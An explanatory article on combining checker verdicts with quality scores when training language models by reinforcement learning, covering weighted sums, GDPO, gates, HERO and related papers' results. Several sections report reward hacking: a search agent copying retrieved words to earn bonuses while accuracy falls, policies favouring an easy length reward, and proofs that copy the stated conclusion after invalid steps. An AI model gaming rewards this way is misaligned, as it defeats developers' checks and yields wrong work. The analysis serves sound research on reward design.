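People could check samples of the automatic labels. In *ProofVerifier*, three language models between them made five judgements of each proof, and Yang and colleagues kept only the proofs on which all five judgements agreed. They divided the data into batches by problem source, proof-generation method and model, and people audited a sample from each batch. The researchers discarded any batch in which people agreed with too few of the labels.

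Of 30 batches, 12 failed the audit, even though the models had been unanimous on every proof in them. People agreed with 94.3% of the labels they checked in the other 18. The audits took less than 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 for labelling everything by hand. They were worth the time because the models were often unreliable even when unanimous.

Judges from other companies can catch some errors too. NVIDIA's system accepted a proof only if two versions of its Nemotron model gave it full marks in all 16 of their judgements. To test this rule, Moshkov and colleagues had a jury of three outside models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) grade 300 proofs. The rule had accepted 25 of them, and the jury gave full marks to 23 of those. Of the other two, one got 6 out of 7 because of a small formal gap, and one got 0 because it relied on a false symmetry and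 a counterexample refuted its result.

A third version of Nemotron had also given the refuted proof full marks eight times out of eight, so adding it to the panel would not have helped. The rule also rejected 81% of the proofs that the jury considered correct. This is tolerable in a search, which can keep revising a rejected proof, but a training reward with the same rule would give no credit to most good proofs.

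The jury also makes grading errors. NVIDIA entered its system in the 2026 IMO, where official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Nemotron and the jury each put the total at about 32. The difference came entirely from two problems on which the official graders gave one point each. The excess is small, but models from four companies overscored the same two problems.

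A proof assistant such as Lean can check a finished proof without relying on a model's opinion of it. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write each step of a proof both in words and in Lean, without showing them whether Lean accepted it. Steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failed step and all later ones count as incorrect. The researchers used 10,634 such proofs, with no human labels, to train judges that read only the words.

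One of these judges, with 4 billion parameters, did better on four of five tests than the same model trained on PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human step labels. On olympiad proofs graded by people, its accuracy, averaged over correct and incorrect proofs, was 66.4%, compared with 57.0% for the PRM800K version. PRM800K consists mostly of shorter solutions with final answers, so part of the advantage may come from training on proofs rather than from Lean's labels.

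When a step fails in Lean, a language model also has to decide whether the mathematics is wrong or only the Lean code is faulty. Claude Opus 5 audited 30 steps from each of the two most common types of supposed mathematical error, and judged 13 in each to be sound. This makes another of the paper's findings hard to interpret. Four leading commercial models all disagreed with Lean's labels on the same 26 proofs in a test set of 200, which could mean that the models share weaknesses or that some of the labels are wrong.

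Expert grades also contain errors. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that human graders had given full marks but GPT-5 had rejected. GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders missed in nine of them and a minor error in another nine, while its objections to the other two were nonsense. In similar cases, Gemini 3 Pro was right about a critical error in eight of ten proofs. The much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B was right in one of 20, and 18 of its objections were nonsense. The researchers classified these cases themselves, so the exact counts depend on their reading of the proofs. Expert grades can usefully correct a weak judge, but a strong judge trained on them would sometimes lose reward for finding a real error.

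## What happens when the two scores are added?

When a developer adds a quality score to the checker's verdict, good prose can make up for a wrong answer. Whether it does depends on the weights, on how much each score varies between rollouts, and on how easily the policy can raise each one. Sums have worked well for choosing between finished responses, but training a policy on them is riskier because the policy can raise the total through the easier score and neglect the other.

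### Separate rewards for separate questions

Some systems that use both kinds of reward rarely add them. They send questions with a known answer to a checker and open-ended requests to a preference model. StepFun's *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model that handles images and text this way. The model trained for 600 iterations on checkable questions, then for 300 on requests that had no checkable answer. In the second stage, a reward model scored each rollout by comparing it with a response from a stronger model. StepFun calls this stage learning from human feedback, although the comparison responses came from its own models.

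Even here the separation is incomplete. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked the answers to many of the checkable questions, and it also penalised correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. In the open-ended stage, a made-up reference or link set the whole reward to zero.

A strict split avoids any trade-off between correctness and quality, but leaves each score's mistakes uncorrected. The dice question would go to the checker, which would give solutions A and B the same reward. To tell them apart, the developer has to score each response both ways and combine the results.

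### The weighted sum

The simplest combination is

$$r = w\,c + (1-w)\,q$$

where *c* is the checker's verdict (1 or 0), *q* is the quality score, and *w* is the weight on the check. With a weight of 0.2, solution B earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, while solution D earns 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The fluent wrong answer therefore beats the accepted one. Here are the totals at four weights:

| Weight on the check | A | B | C | D | Order |
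|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.56 | A, C, D, B |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.53 | A, C, B, D |
| 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.49 | A, B, C, D |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.35 | A, B, C, D |

B overtakes D when *w* exceeds 0.3(1 − *w*), or when *w* is above 0.3/1.3, about 0.23. It overtakes C when *w* is above 0.4/1.4, about 0.29. Between these two weights the order is arguably the best available, with the two sound solutions first and the wrong answer last. But the range is narrow, and different quality scores would move it.

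A developer who wants every accepted answer to outscore every rejected one needs a weight above 0.5, assuming that quality scores run from 0 to 1. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed range, so the developer must rescale them before any weight can guarantee this. The guarantee also applies when the checker wrongly rejects an answer. C has the right answer and good reasoning, but with a weight above 0.5, no quality score could lift it above B. This matters most on hard problems, where checkers often reject correct answers.

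GRPO makes the choice of weight matter more, because even a tiny difference in total score can produce a full-size update. In a group of only B and D, a weight of 0.22 gives D an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1, and a weight of 0.24 reverses them.

The weight is also a poor guide to a score's influence on the policy, which depends on the weight multiplied by the score's spread within the group. The checker's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 when it accepts half of the rollouts, 0.33 when it accepts seven out of eight, and zero when it accepts all of them. As the policy improves, the quality score gains influence even if the weights stay the same.

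When all the verdicts agree, the weight on the quality score has no effect. Suppose the developer gives quality a weight of only 0.01, as a tie-breaker. The differences between the totals are then a hundred times smaller than the differences in quality, but so is their standard deviation, and dividing by it gives the same advantages as quality alone. Unanimous verdicts are common, so even a tie-breaker could determine the entire reward-based part of the update on many questions.

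### Adding checks to a preference model

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, tested a sum on responses to factual questions and detailed instructions. Their system, RewardAgent, scores a response *y* to an instruction *x* as

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the preference model's score, each $a_i$ is the score from one check, and $A_x$ is the set of checks that apply to the instruction. The preference model is ArmoRM, which has 19 criteria. The researchers set λ and every $w_i$ to 1.

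Suppose that the instruction is "Say who invented dynamite, in under 50 words and without commas", and that one response names Alfred Nobel and the other Ascanio Sobrero. RewardAgent works in three stages:

1. A router, which is a language model, reads the instruction and a description of each check. It would select both the factuality check and the constraint check here.
2. The factuality check compares the two responses, finds that they name different inventors, writes a query to settle the matter, gathers evidence and scores both responses. The constraint check lists the requirements that a program can test, writes a short Python script for each, repairs scripts that fail to run, and averages the results. One script would count the words and another would look for commas.
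3. The last stage adds these scores to ArmoRM's.

When the system compares two responses, it looks up only the claims on which they differ. This saves effort, but the factuality check cannot detect an error that both responses share.

Only the Python scripts are checkers in the strict sense, and a language model wrote them. For factual claims, the language model generates the evidence itself by default, though a search engine can supply it instead. The default scored slightly higher overall (72.5%, against 70.3% with Google), possibly because the search results contained irrelevant material. Much of the "verifiable correctness" in RewardAgent is therefore a second model's judgement, though a more focused one than a general score.

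Peng and colleagues tested how often RewardAgent preferred the better of two responses. They used the chat questions from RM-Bench, the knowledge questions from JudgeBench, and IFBench, a new set of 444 instructions with several constraints each. With GPT-4o mini running the router and the checks, RewardAgent averaged 72.5%, compared with 56.5% for ArmoRM alone and 45.9% for GPT-4o mini alone. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the other models tested, reached 69.1%.

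Adding the two scores raised accuracy most where the preference model was weakest. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favours the worse response, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 60.2%. On pairs from IFBench in which the worse response broke just one constraint, it rose from 59.5% to 78.0%.

The researchers also replaced each check with a single score that GPT-4o mini gave directly, and in a separate test they chose the right check for each benchmark by hand:

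| Version | RM-Bench (chat) | JudgeBench (knowledge) | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM alone | 55.7% | 51.9% | 62.9% |
| RewardAgent | 73.1% | 68.2% | 75.5% |
| Factuality check replaced | 54.0% | 52.9% | 73.6% |
| Constraint check replaced | 74.7% | 66.2% | 60.4% |
| Both replaced | 55.4% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| Right check chosen by hand | 76.7% | 70.1% | 77.5% |

(The RM-Bench and IFBench figures for ArmoRM alone are averages calculated from the published results for each difficulty level.)

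With both checks replaced, the system only adds two models' judgements and does little better than ArmoRM. Almost all of the benefit therefore comes from looking up the disputed fact or running the script. The last row suggests that an unnecessary check can do harm, since its score is still added to the sum. This was a much bigger problem for a version of RewardAgent that used the weaker Llama3-8B. Choosing the check by hand raised its accuracy on JudgeBench from 52.9% to 73.1%.

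In a further test, two models each wrote 32 responses per question, and RewardAgent or ArmoRM picked one. RewardAgent's picks did better than ArmoRM's on factual questions and on two sets of instructions with constraints. This held even when the responses came from GPT-4o, which is stronger than the model running the checks.

Peng and colleagues then trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour the chosen response in each pair over the rejected one. Zephyr wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 instructions, and this time the cheaper Llama version of RewardAgent scored them. For each instruction, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

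| Test | Before training | Pairs chosen by ArmoRM | Pairs chosen by RewardAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 54.8 | 51.6 | 55.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 39.5 | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| IFEval (constraints) | 43.3 | 52.7 | 58.2 |
| CELLO (complex instructions) | 51.5 | 58.1 | 65.7 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.1 |

Training on ArmoRM's preferences made the model worse at recalling facts, and adding the checks prevented this. When the pairs came from an existing dataset of other models' responses, RewardAgent did better than ArmoRM on four tests and worse on three.

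These experiments support adding checks to a preference model, but they don't show whether a policy would learn to exploit the sum. The training pairs were fixed in advance, so Zephyr couldn't generate new responses during training and learn from their scores which part of the reward was easiest to raise. The tests also contained no long reasoning.

Fixed weights of 1 are crude, and Peng and colleagues suggest letting the weights depend on the instruction. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed sum with a judge that has a library of rubrics, reference answers, checklists, programs and rules for resolving conflicts between them. The judge opens only those relevant to the question, records its evidence on each criterion, and then makes an overall decision.

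On the dice question, such a judge could accept C after seeing that the checker had rejected it because of its wording. Chen and colleagues report that this kind of judge did better than ordinary judges on benchmarks, in picking the best of several responses, and in reinforcement learning. The drawback is that, unlike with a weighted sum, nobody can calculate in advance how much good writing it would take to outweigh a failed check.

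### Normalising each reward before adding

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, identify a further problem with using GRPO on a sum. Take two rewards that can each be 0 or 1, and a group of two rollouts. If the first rollout earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are (0, 1). If the second earns both, the totals are (0, 2). GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, −0.71 and +0.71, so satisfying both requirements is reinforced no more strongly than satisfying one. (Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides by *G* − 1. Dividing by *G* would give −1 and +1.)

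Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group first and adds the results afterwards:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

A second normalisation, across the whole training batch, keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. Before that step, totals of (0, 1) give advantages of ±0.71 and totals of (0, 2) give ±1.41, so the two cases remain distinct.

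GDPO also treats weights differently. When the checker's verdicts in a group all agree, GDPO multiplies the quality score's advantages by its weight, and no later step within the group cancels that weight. A tie-breaker with a weight of 0.01 therefore produces small advantages compared with those in groups where the verdicts differ.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to continuous scores in *BalCapRLa*. They prove that if the other rollouts stay the same, GRPO on a sum treats two responses with equal totals identically, however different their individual scores are. With equal weights, it would treat a correct solution with a quality score of 0 the same as a wrong one with a quality score of 1.

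GDPO also loses some distinctions, because it still reduces each rollout's rewards to one number. Suppose three rollouts earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. The two sets of normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and all three advantages are zero. Liu and colleagues give this example but write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages.

For the four dice solutions, with equal weights, the two methods give these advantages:

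| Solution | Add, then normalise | Normalise each, then add |
|---|---|---|
| A: sound, accepted | +1.44 | +2.07 |
| B: errors cancel, accepted | +0.41 | −0.60 |
| C: sound, format missed | −0.83 | −0.47 |
| D: wrong, fluent | −1.03 | −1.00 |

(Using the sample standard deviation would shrink the values in the last column to 1.79, −0.52, −0.40 and −0.87 without changing their order.) GDPO pushes the policy away from B, although the checker accepted it, and ranks it below C, which the checker rejected. This is the right outcome if the quality scores are accurate. If B were a sound but terse solution and the reward model penalized short answers, the policy would learn to avoid correct work.

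The reversal happens because the quality scores vary less than the checker's verdicts. Their standard deviation is 0.19, compared with 0.5 for the verdicts. GDPO divides each score by its standard deviation, which enlarges differences in quality more than differences in verdict. Within this group, GDPO with equal weights produces the same ranking as a weighted sum with 27% on the check and 73% on quality.

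*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that normalising rewards before adding them still weights them implicitly, and that conflicting rewards can still interfere with one another.

The hidden weights change from group to group. If the four quality scores were 0.72, 0.67, 0.71 and 0.70, GDPO would give the same advantages as before, but the check would have an effective weight of only 4%. Such small differences between quality scores could easily be noise in the reward model. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for ordinary GRPO. Dividing by the spread sets a minimum level of noise in each update, and this minimum doubles when the variance of the rewards within the group halves.

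### Results with separate normalisation

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three tasks. In the first, small Qwen models learned to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for the required format. Averaged over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it formatted 80.7% of its outputs correctly with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The gains for a 3-billion-parameter model were smaller. Leaving the standard deviation out of GRPO also distinguishes (0, 1) from (0, 2), but it did not help, and the smaller model trained this way never produced the right format.

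The second task combined a reward for correct maths answers with one for staying under 4,000 tokens. These were the results on the AIME:

| Model | Accuracy: before / GRPO / GDPO | Over 4,000 tokens: before / GRPO / GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 23.1% / 29.4% | 91.5% / 10.8% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 50.2% / 53.1% | 85.6% / 2.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 54.6% / 56.9% | 71.3% / 2.5% / 0.1% |

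All three models became less accurate on the AIME as they were trained to give shorter answers, but their accuracy fell less with GDPO than with GRPO. Across five maths benchmarks and three models, the GDPO versions exceeded the length limit less often in all 15 comparisons. They were more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. On the third task, coding, GDPO's code passed more tests than GRPO's when there were two rewards. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, it passed about as many tests but had fewer bugs.

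Programs supplied every reward in these experiments, so the results provide little evidence about learned quality scores. Ye and colleagues came closer with image captions, which language models judged for accuracy, completeness and writing. They found that normalising each score separately worked better than applying GRPO to the sum, but captions involve much less reasoning than a proof or a maths solution.

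In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit. They trained four coding models with seven rewards, including one for passing every test and one for resembling the reference program. Averaged over four benchmarks, GDPO and GRPO scored within 0.2 points of each other for the three smaller models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, GDPO scored 48.9% and GRPO scored 47.3%.

CorrGRPO, the paper's own method, did best at every size, with 51.5% for the largest model. It keeps the plain sum but divides it by a number calculated from the correlations between the rewards, so that a reward with a large range does not determine the size of the update. This does not change the plain sum's ranking within a group, so with equal weights on the dice question, B would still rank above C.

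### When one reward is easier to earn

Neither normalisation method stopped the policy from optimising the easier reward first. In the maths experiment, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B reached an almost perfect length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness reward fell. The correctness reward later recovered and kept improving under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

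Liu and colleagues tried to correct this in the 7-billion-parameter model by reducing the weight on length while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME solutions by at most 1.3 points. The model clearly relaxed its limit only when the weight was 0.25. They conclude that when one objective is much easier than another, a policy may pursue the easier one regardless of the priorities the developer meant the weights to set.

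The published figures suggest why the weights had so little effect. GRPO training cut the share of overlong AIME solutions by 83.5 points and accuracy by 5.2 points. With a length weight of *w*, the change in average reward is

$$0.835\,w - 0.052$$

which is positive for any weight above about 0.06. This is a rough estimate, because the training questions were different and had a tighter cap on length. Still, all the weights that the researchers tried were well above it. The policy was doing what the sum rewarded, and the developers had underestimated how cheaply it could earn the length reward.

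The same calculation applies to a quality score. If a policy gains 0.3 in quality but loses 0.05 in accuracy by writing more fluently, its total score rises whenever the weight on quality is more than a sixth of the weight on correctness. A developer can't choose a safe weight without knowing how easily the policy can raise each score, and this usually becomes clear only during training. Liu and colleagues got more predictable results by counting the length reward only for correct answers, which is a form of gate.

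### A rising reward and falling accuracy

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run in which a sum of this kind went badly wrong. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter model that answered questions by searching for information. Its reward had five parts:

- a score for how far the answer overlapped with the reference answer
- a bonus for answers whose words appeared in the retrieved passages
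- a penalty for each search
- a penalty for repeating similar searches
- a penalty for badly formed search commands.

Only the first part depended on the answer being right. The model could earn the bonus and avoid the penalties with a wrong answer.

At around step 500, about 26.8% of the model's answers to held-out questions exactly matched the reference. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to about 19.9%. The retrieved passages supported about 88% of answers, and the model was making about one search per question. At step 1,302, the run collapsed into overlong, truncated output. Verma doubled the maximum length, but the collapse returned at step 1,416, so the length limit was not the underlying cause.

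Verma writes that the model had learned to search a lot to look diligent. But the figure of one search per question suggests that the model was searching once and copying words from the result, which would earn the bonus for supported answers and keep the search penalties low. Either way, the model was improving on the parts of the reward that did not require a correct answer.

The seven-point fall is less certain than the published decimals imply, partly because it comes from one practitioner's account of one run. Exact match is also stricter than the overlap score in the reward, so some of the fall may come from answers that were partly right. Verma acknowledges that later evaluations of the same project gave conflicting results, and that some early ones used only about 36 questions per dataset.

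Verma also tried normalising the rewards separately, using a different method also called GDPO. None of the four versions beat the best earlier system. Verma blames correlations between the rewards. However, one version crashed, another ran out of memory, and the later ones also changed the rewards, so these failures are weak evidence against the NVIDIA method.

A run without the extra rewards, which rewarded only overlap with the reference answer, also failed. The model started making large numbers of pointless searches, and the run collapsed by about step 600. The run with the plain sum lasted longer, although its accuracy declined. Verma eventually kept all five parts but made the four extra rewards count only to the extent that the answer was correct.

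## What happens when the check limits the quality score?

When the checker's verdict limits how much the quality score can contribute to the reward, a fluent wrong answer can no longer outscore an accepted one. Policies trained under such limits have mostly reached higher accuracy than policies trained on a plain sum of the two scores. However, when the checker wrongly rejects an answer, good reasoning can't make up for the error. Many of the published gains are small, and most of the tests graded only final answers, so there is much weaker evidence that the reasoning itself improved.

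### Gates and bounded ranges

The strictest limit is a gate, which multiplies the quality score *q* by the checker's verdict *c* (1 or 0):

$$r = c \cdot q$$

In the dice example, solutions A and B keep their quality scores of 0.9 and 0.4, while C and D get nothing.

HERO, which Tao and colleagues developed at Meta and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, uses bounded ranges instead. The quality score can move the reward only within a narrow band around the verdict:

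$$r = c - \alpha + 2\alpha \cdot \frac{q - q_{\min}}{q_{\max} - q_{\min}}$$

Here $q_{\min}$ and $q_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest quality scores among rollouts for the same question that got the same verdict. The width α can differ between accepted and rejected rollouts, but the experiments used one value for both. With a width of 0.1, accepted solutions receive rewards from 0.9 (worst) to 1.1 (best), and rejected solutions from −0.1 to 0.1.

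| Solution | Gate | Advantage | HERO | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound, accepted | 0.9 | +1.55 | 1.1 | +1.18 |
| B: errors cancel, accepted | 0.4 | +0.20 | 0.9 | +0.78 |
| C: sound, format missed | 0 | −0.88 | 0.1 | −0.78 |
| D: wrong, fluent | 0 | −0.88 | −0.1 | −1.18 |

Both rules keep D below every accepted solution, and HERO does so at any width under 0.5. But they also score C, which is sound, below the nonsensical B, because they treat the checker's verdict as correct. HERO ranks C above D, which the gate cannot do, but training still makes C less probable.

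The gate reduces B's advantage more than HERO does. The checker alone would give B an advantage of +1, which HERO cuts to +0.78 and the gate cuts to +0.20. If B's quality score were below 0.3, the gate would push the policy away from B. This is desirable when the quality score is right about B, but when the score is wrong, the gate under-rewards a sound solution.

HERO also stretches small differences. If two accepted solutions had quality scores of 0.72 and 0.71, they would still earn 1.1 and 0.9.

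### Questions that the policy rarely solves

Suppose a policy solves a question one time in ten and writes eight rollouts. There is a 43% chance that the checker accepts none of them, a 38% chance that it accepts exactly one, and a 19% chance that it accepts two or more.

If the check accepts none of the rollouts in a group, the gate gives them all a reward of zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the check accepts one, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its quality score is 0.9 or 0.1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A lucky solution like B is therefore reinforced as strongly as a proof like A. The gated quality score affects the update only in the remaining 19% of cases, where the check accepts at least two rollouts. A gate therefore mainly refines solutions to questions that the policy can already solve. It offers little protection against flawed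 positives on hard questions, where they are most common.

HERO still produces a signal when every rollout fails. A group containing only C and D would push the policy towards C, which is the right direction. But the width cancels out, like the weight of a tie-breaker in a plain sum, and the quality score alone determines the whole update. (The same happens, under both rules, when the checker accepts every rollout.)

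The danger depends on the reward model. Tao and colleagues trained a policy on their reward model alone, using problems with hard-to-check answers. The average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and close to zero at step 150. Accuracy did not collapse when they used the same reward model on problems with easily checked answers. In a HERO run, groups with mixed verdicts presumably help prevent such a collapse, but on questions with no accepted rollout the policy learns from the same score that failed here.

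### How much HERO gained

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base, which the researchers fine-tuned on 2,000 of its own correct solutions. They then trained it on 2,000 problems that were easy to check, 2,000 that were hard to check, or 1,000 of each. They counted a problem as hard to check if a solution they generated for it failed the checker, so the hard set also contains problems that the model got wrong.

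The easy tests were four maths benchmarks that a program can grade. The hard tests were about 750 textbook problems and HardVerify-Math, the 250 problems on which the researchers had compared checkers. GPT-4o compared the answers with the references. The table gives average accuracy for four rewards. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is a language model that only compares answers and gives no quality score.

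| Training problems | Tests | Reward model | Checker | Judge | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy | 56.4% | 58.3% | 58.1% | 62.0% |
| Easy to check | Hard | 54.6% | 57.1% | 62.5% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Easy | 55.1% | 47.4% | 55.6% | 56.8% |
| Hard to check | Hard | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Easy | 55.1% | 56.1% | 58.0% | 58.8% |
| Mixed | Hard | 54.0% | 58.9% | 63.3% | 64.1% |

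(The paper's discussion gives 47.4% as the checker's result on the hard tests, but its table shows this figure for the easy ones. The reward model's scores on all four easy benchmarks are also identical for hard and mixed training, which looks like a copying error.)

The most convincing result is HERO's 9.2-point lead over the checker on the hard tests after training on easy problems. On HardVerify-Math alone, the lead was 12.2 points, or about 30 problems, too many to attribute to the choice of test questions. The lead on the easy tests was 3.7 points, more than half of it from one benchmark, AMC. After training on hard problems, HERO led the checker by only 2.3 points on the hard tests, and HERO, the checker and the reward model all scored between 58% and 60% on HardVerify-Math.

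The ordering was the same for a second, weaker model, OctoThinker-8B. HERO had the highest average in all six comparisons, beating the better of the checker and the reward model by 2.0 to 5.6 points. This consistency is stronger evidence than any single figure, although the published averages do not show how much the results would vary between repeated training runs.

With easy training problems, the judge alone recovered 5.4 points of the 9.2-point gain, and with mixed problems it came within a point of HERO on both sets of tests. Much of HERO's advantage over the checker may therefore come from the checker's weaknesses rather than from any preference for better reasoning. HERO's reward model was trained on whether answers were correct, and none of these tests examined the reasoning.

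### Which parts of HERO mattered

Tao and colleagues also varied the reward while training on easy problems. In this table, the last column covers HardVerify-Math only.

| Reward | Easy tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Plain sum, 10% of weight on the check | 57.6% | 60.2% |
| Plain sum, 50% on the check | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Plain sum, 90% on the check | 55.9% | 60.4% |
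| HERO without quality scores | 59.4% | 62.2% |
| HERO, quality scores for accepted answers only | 60.3% | 65.2% |
| HERO, quality scores for rejected answers only | 61.4% | 68.4% |
| HERO, quality scores for both | 62.0% | 73.2% |
| HERO with a 72-billion-parameter reward model | 62.8% | 71.4% |

The plain sum was slightly worse than the checker alone at two of the three weights, and only 0.4 points better on each test when the check had half the weight. The comparison may have put sums at a disadvantage, because the reward model's raw scores vary by many points and the researchers describe no rescaling before the addition. If they added raw scores, a ten-point gap between two solutions would outweigh the check's verdict even with 90% of the weight on the check. The result is good evidence against adding unscaled scores, but weaker evidence against a carefully scaled sum.

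Scoring the rejected answers helped more than scoring the accepted ones, with gains of 6.2 and 3.0 points respectively on HardVerify-Math. The difference is about eight problems, so the ranking is plausible but not certain. It is still surprising, because part of the method's appeal is that it can tell A from B, yet the larger benefit seems to have come from comparing solutions like C and D.

The widths support this reading. The best width for easy training problems was 0.05, which would give B an advantage of +0.90 in the dice example instead of the checker's +1. Such a small change is unlikely to explain a 12-point gain. HERO differs much more from the checker in groups with unanimous verdicts, where the checker gives no signal.

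Wider ranges did worse on these problems. A width of 0.1 gave 60.3% on the easy tests and 69.8% on HardVerify-Math, and a width of 0.2 gave 59.4% and 68.6%. For mixed training problems, the best width was 0.1. The main results use the best width for each case, apparently chosen using the same tests, so they slightly overstate performance. But even the worst width beat the checker.

Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with one ten times larger brought no clear gain. Scores rose by 0.8 points on the easy tests and fell by 1.8 points on HardVerify-Math. Neither change is large enough to interpret, because HERO without quality scores and the checker alone give almost the same reward, yet those two runs also differ by about a point on each test.

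HERO has one more component, a weight for each question:

$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(\sigma - \bar\sigma)}}$$

The weight grows with σ, the standard deviation of the quality scores for that question, compared with its running average $\bar\sigma$, and it ranged from 0.4 to 3.0 in the experiments. Adding it raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on the easy tests and from 69.4% to 73.2% on HardVerify-Math. However, the published formula multiplies every reward in a group by the same *w*, which GRPO would cancel when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The researchers call the method "advantage reweighting", so they may have applied the weight after the division. If they did not, the gain would have to be noise.

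### What happens when the gate is removed

Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, compared a gated reward directly with ungated ones. Their problems come in three parts, each building on the last, and the third usually asks for a proof. During training, the prompt includes worked answers to the first two parts as hints. The reward is

$$r = c \cdot \left(0.6 + 0.4 \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{p}{4}\right)\right)$$

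where *p* is a score from 1 to 5 for the quality of the reasoning. An accepted proof earns between 0.7 and 1, and a rejected one earns nothing. A language model, o3-mini, compares each proof with a human-written reference and supplies both *c* and *p*, so the "check" here is also a judgement.

With the gate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 45.65% of the 46 test problems (21 problems), compared with 41.30% (19) with a partial gate and 39.13% (18) with a plain weighted sum. These scores are averages over three training runs, but under another setting in the same study, runs ranged from 11 to 16 problems solved. Gated runs with slightly different values for the constants 0.6 and 4 scored between 39.4% and 42.8%, no better than the ungated ones. A difference of three problems is too small to show that the gate raised accuracy.

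In the ungated run, 34.2% of the wrong responses had a high reasoning score (3 or more). The judge's instructions capped wrong responses at 3, so about a third of the failed proofs got the highest score available to them. Tu and colleagues explain that a question of the form "prove that..." states the conclusion, so a model can copy it and put invalid steps before it. A gate would withhold the reward that a plain sum would give these responses.

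The published rate for the gated run is 0%, probably because the rule cancels the reward for every wrong response. The policy may still have been writing plausible but wrong proofs.

### Gates in larger systems

The gate's weakness on hard questions shaped the design of *SCOPE-RL*, which trains in two stages. The first stage has no quality score. If the policy solves a question in fewer than half of its attempts, the system adds easier sub-questions to the prompt, and a program checks each answer. A sub-question earns credit only if the policy has answered all the earlier ones correctly. The second stage returns to the original questions and applies a gated quality score:

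$$r = c \cdot u \cdot \prod_k (1 - \lambda_k f_k) \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha \ln(N+1)}$$

A language model labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversal or an error. Here *u* is the share of useful steps, the $f_k$ are the shares of the other four types, the $\lambda_k$ set their penalties, and *N* is the number of steps. Adding six redundant steps to a solution with six useful ones lowers *u* from 1 to 0.5 and cuts the reward by more than half.

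The base model was Qwen3-8B. The next table shows average accuracy on four science and maths tests, the share of steps a judge considered useful, and solution length, for two sets of training problems.

| Training problems | Stage | Accuracy | Useful steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Math | Ordinary GRPO | 55.8% | 56.8% | 6,936 |
| DAPO-Math | Checked sub-questions | 65.9% | 60.7% | 6,948 |
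| DAPO-Math | Gated quality score added | 66.4% | 64.5% | 5,815 |
| Big-Math | Ordinary GRPO | 53.6% | 59.7% | 8,228 |
| Big-Math | Checked sub-questions | 62.4% | 61.9% | 6,245 |
| Big-Math | Gated quality score added | 64.8% | 66.5% | 5,994 |

The checked sub-questions produced most of the increase in accuracy, about ten points in one case and nine in the other. The gated quality score added 0.5 and 2.4 points. The 0.5 points reflect three more correct answers on GPQA, two more correct attempts on the 2024 AIME and one fewer on the 2025 AIME. These differences are no evidence of an improvement. The 2.4 points come mainly from the two AIME tests, which have only 60 questions in total.

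The form of the quality score mattered more than whether there was one. When the judge gave the reasoning one overall score instead of labelling each step, accuracy on the DAPO-Math version was 64.0%, lower than before the quality stage began. Mixing the two stages from the start gave 61.0%, which fits the argument that a gate works only if the policy already succeeds fairly often.

The quality score made solutions shorter and raised the share of useful steps. Three experts compared 200 pairs of correct solutions and preferred the final model's to ordinary GRPO's, by 70.5% to 29.5% overall. But they did not compare the final model with the model after the first stage, so some of that preference may be due to the sub-questions.

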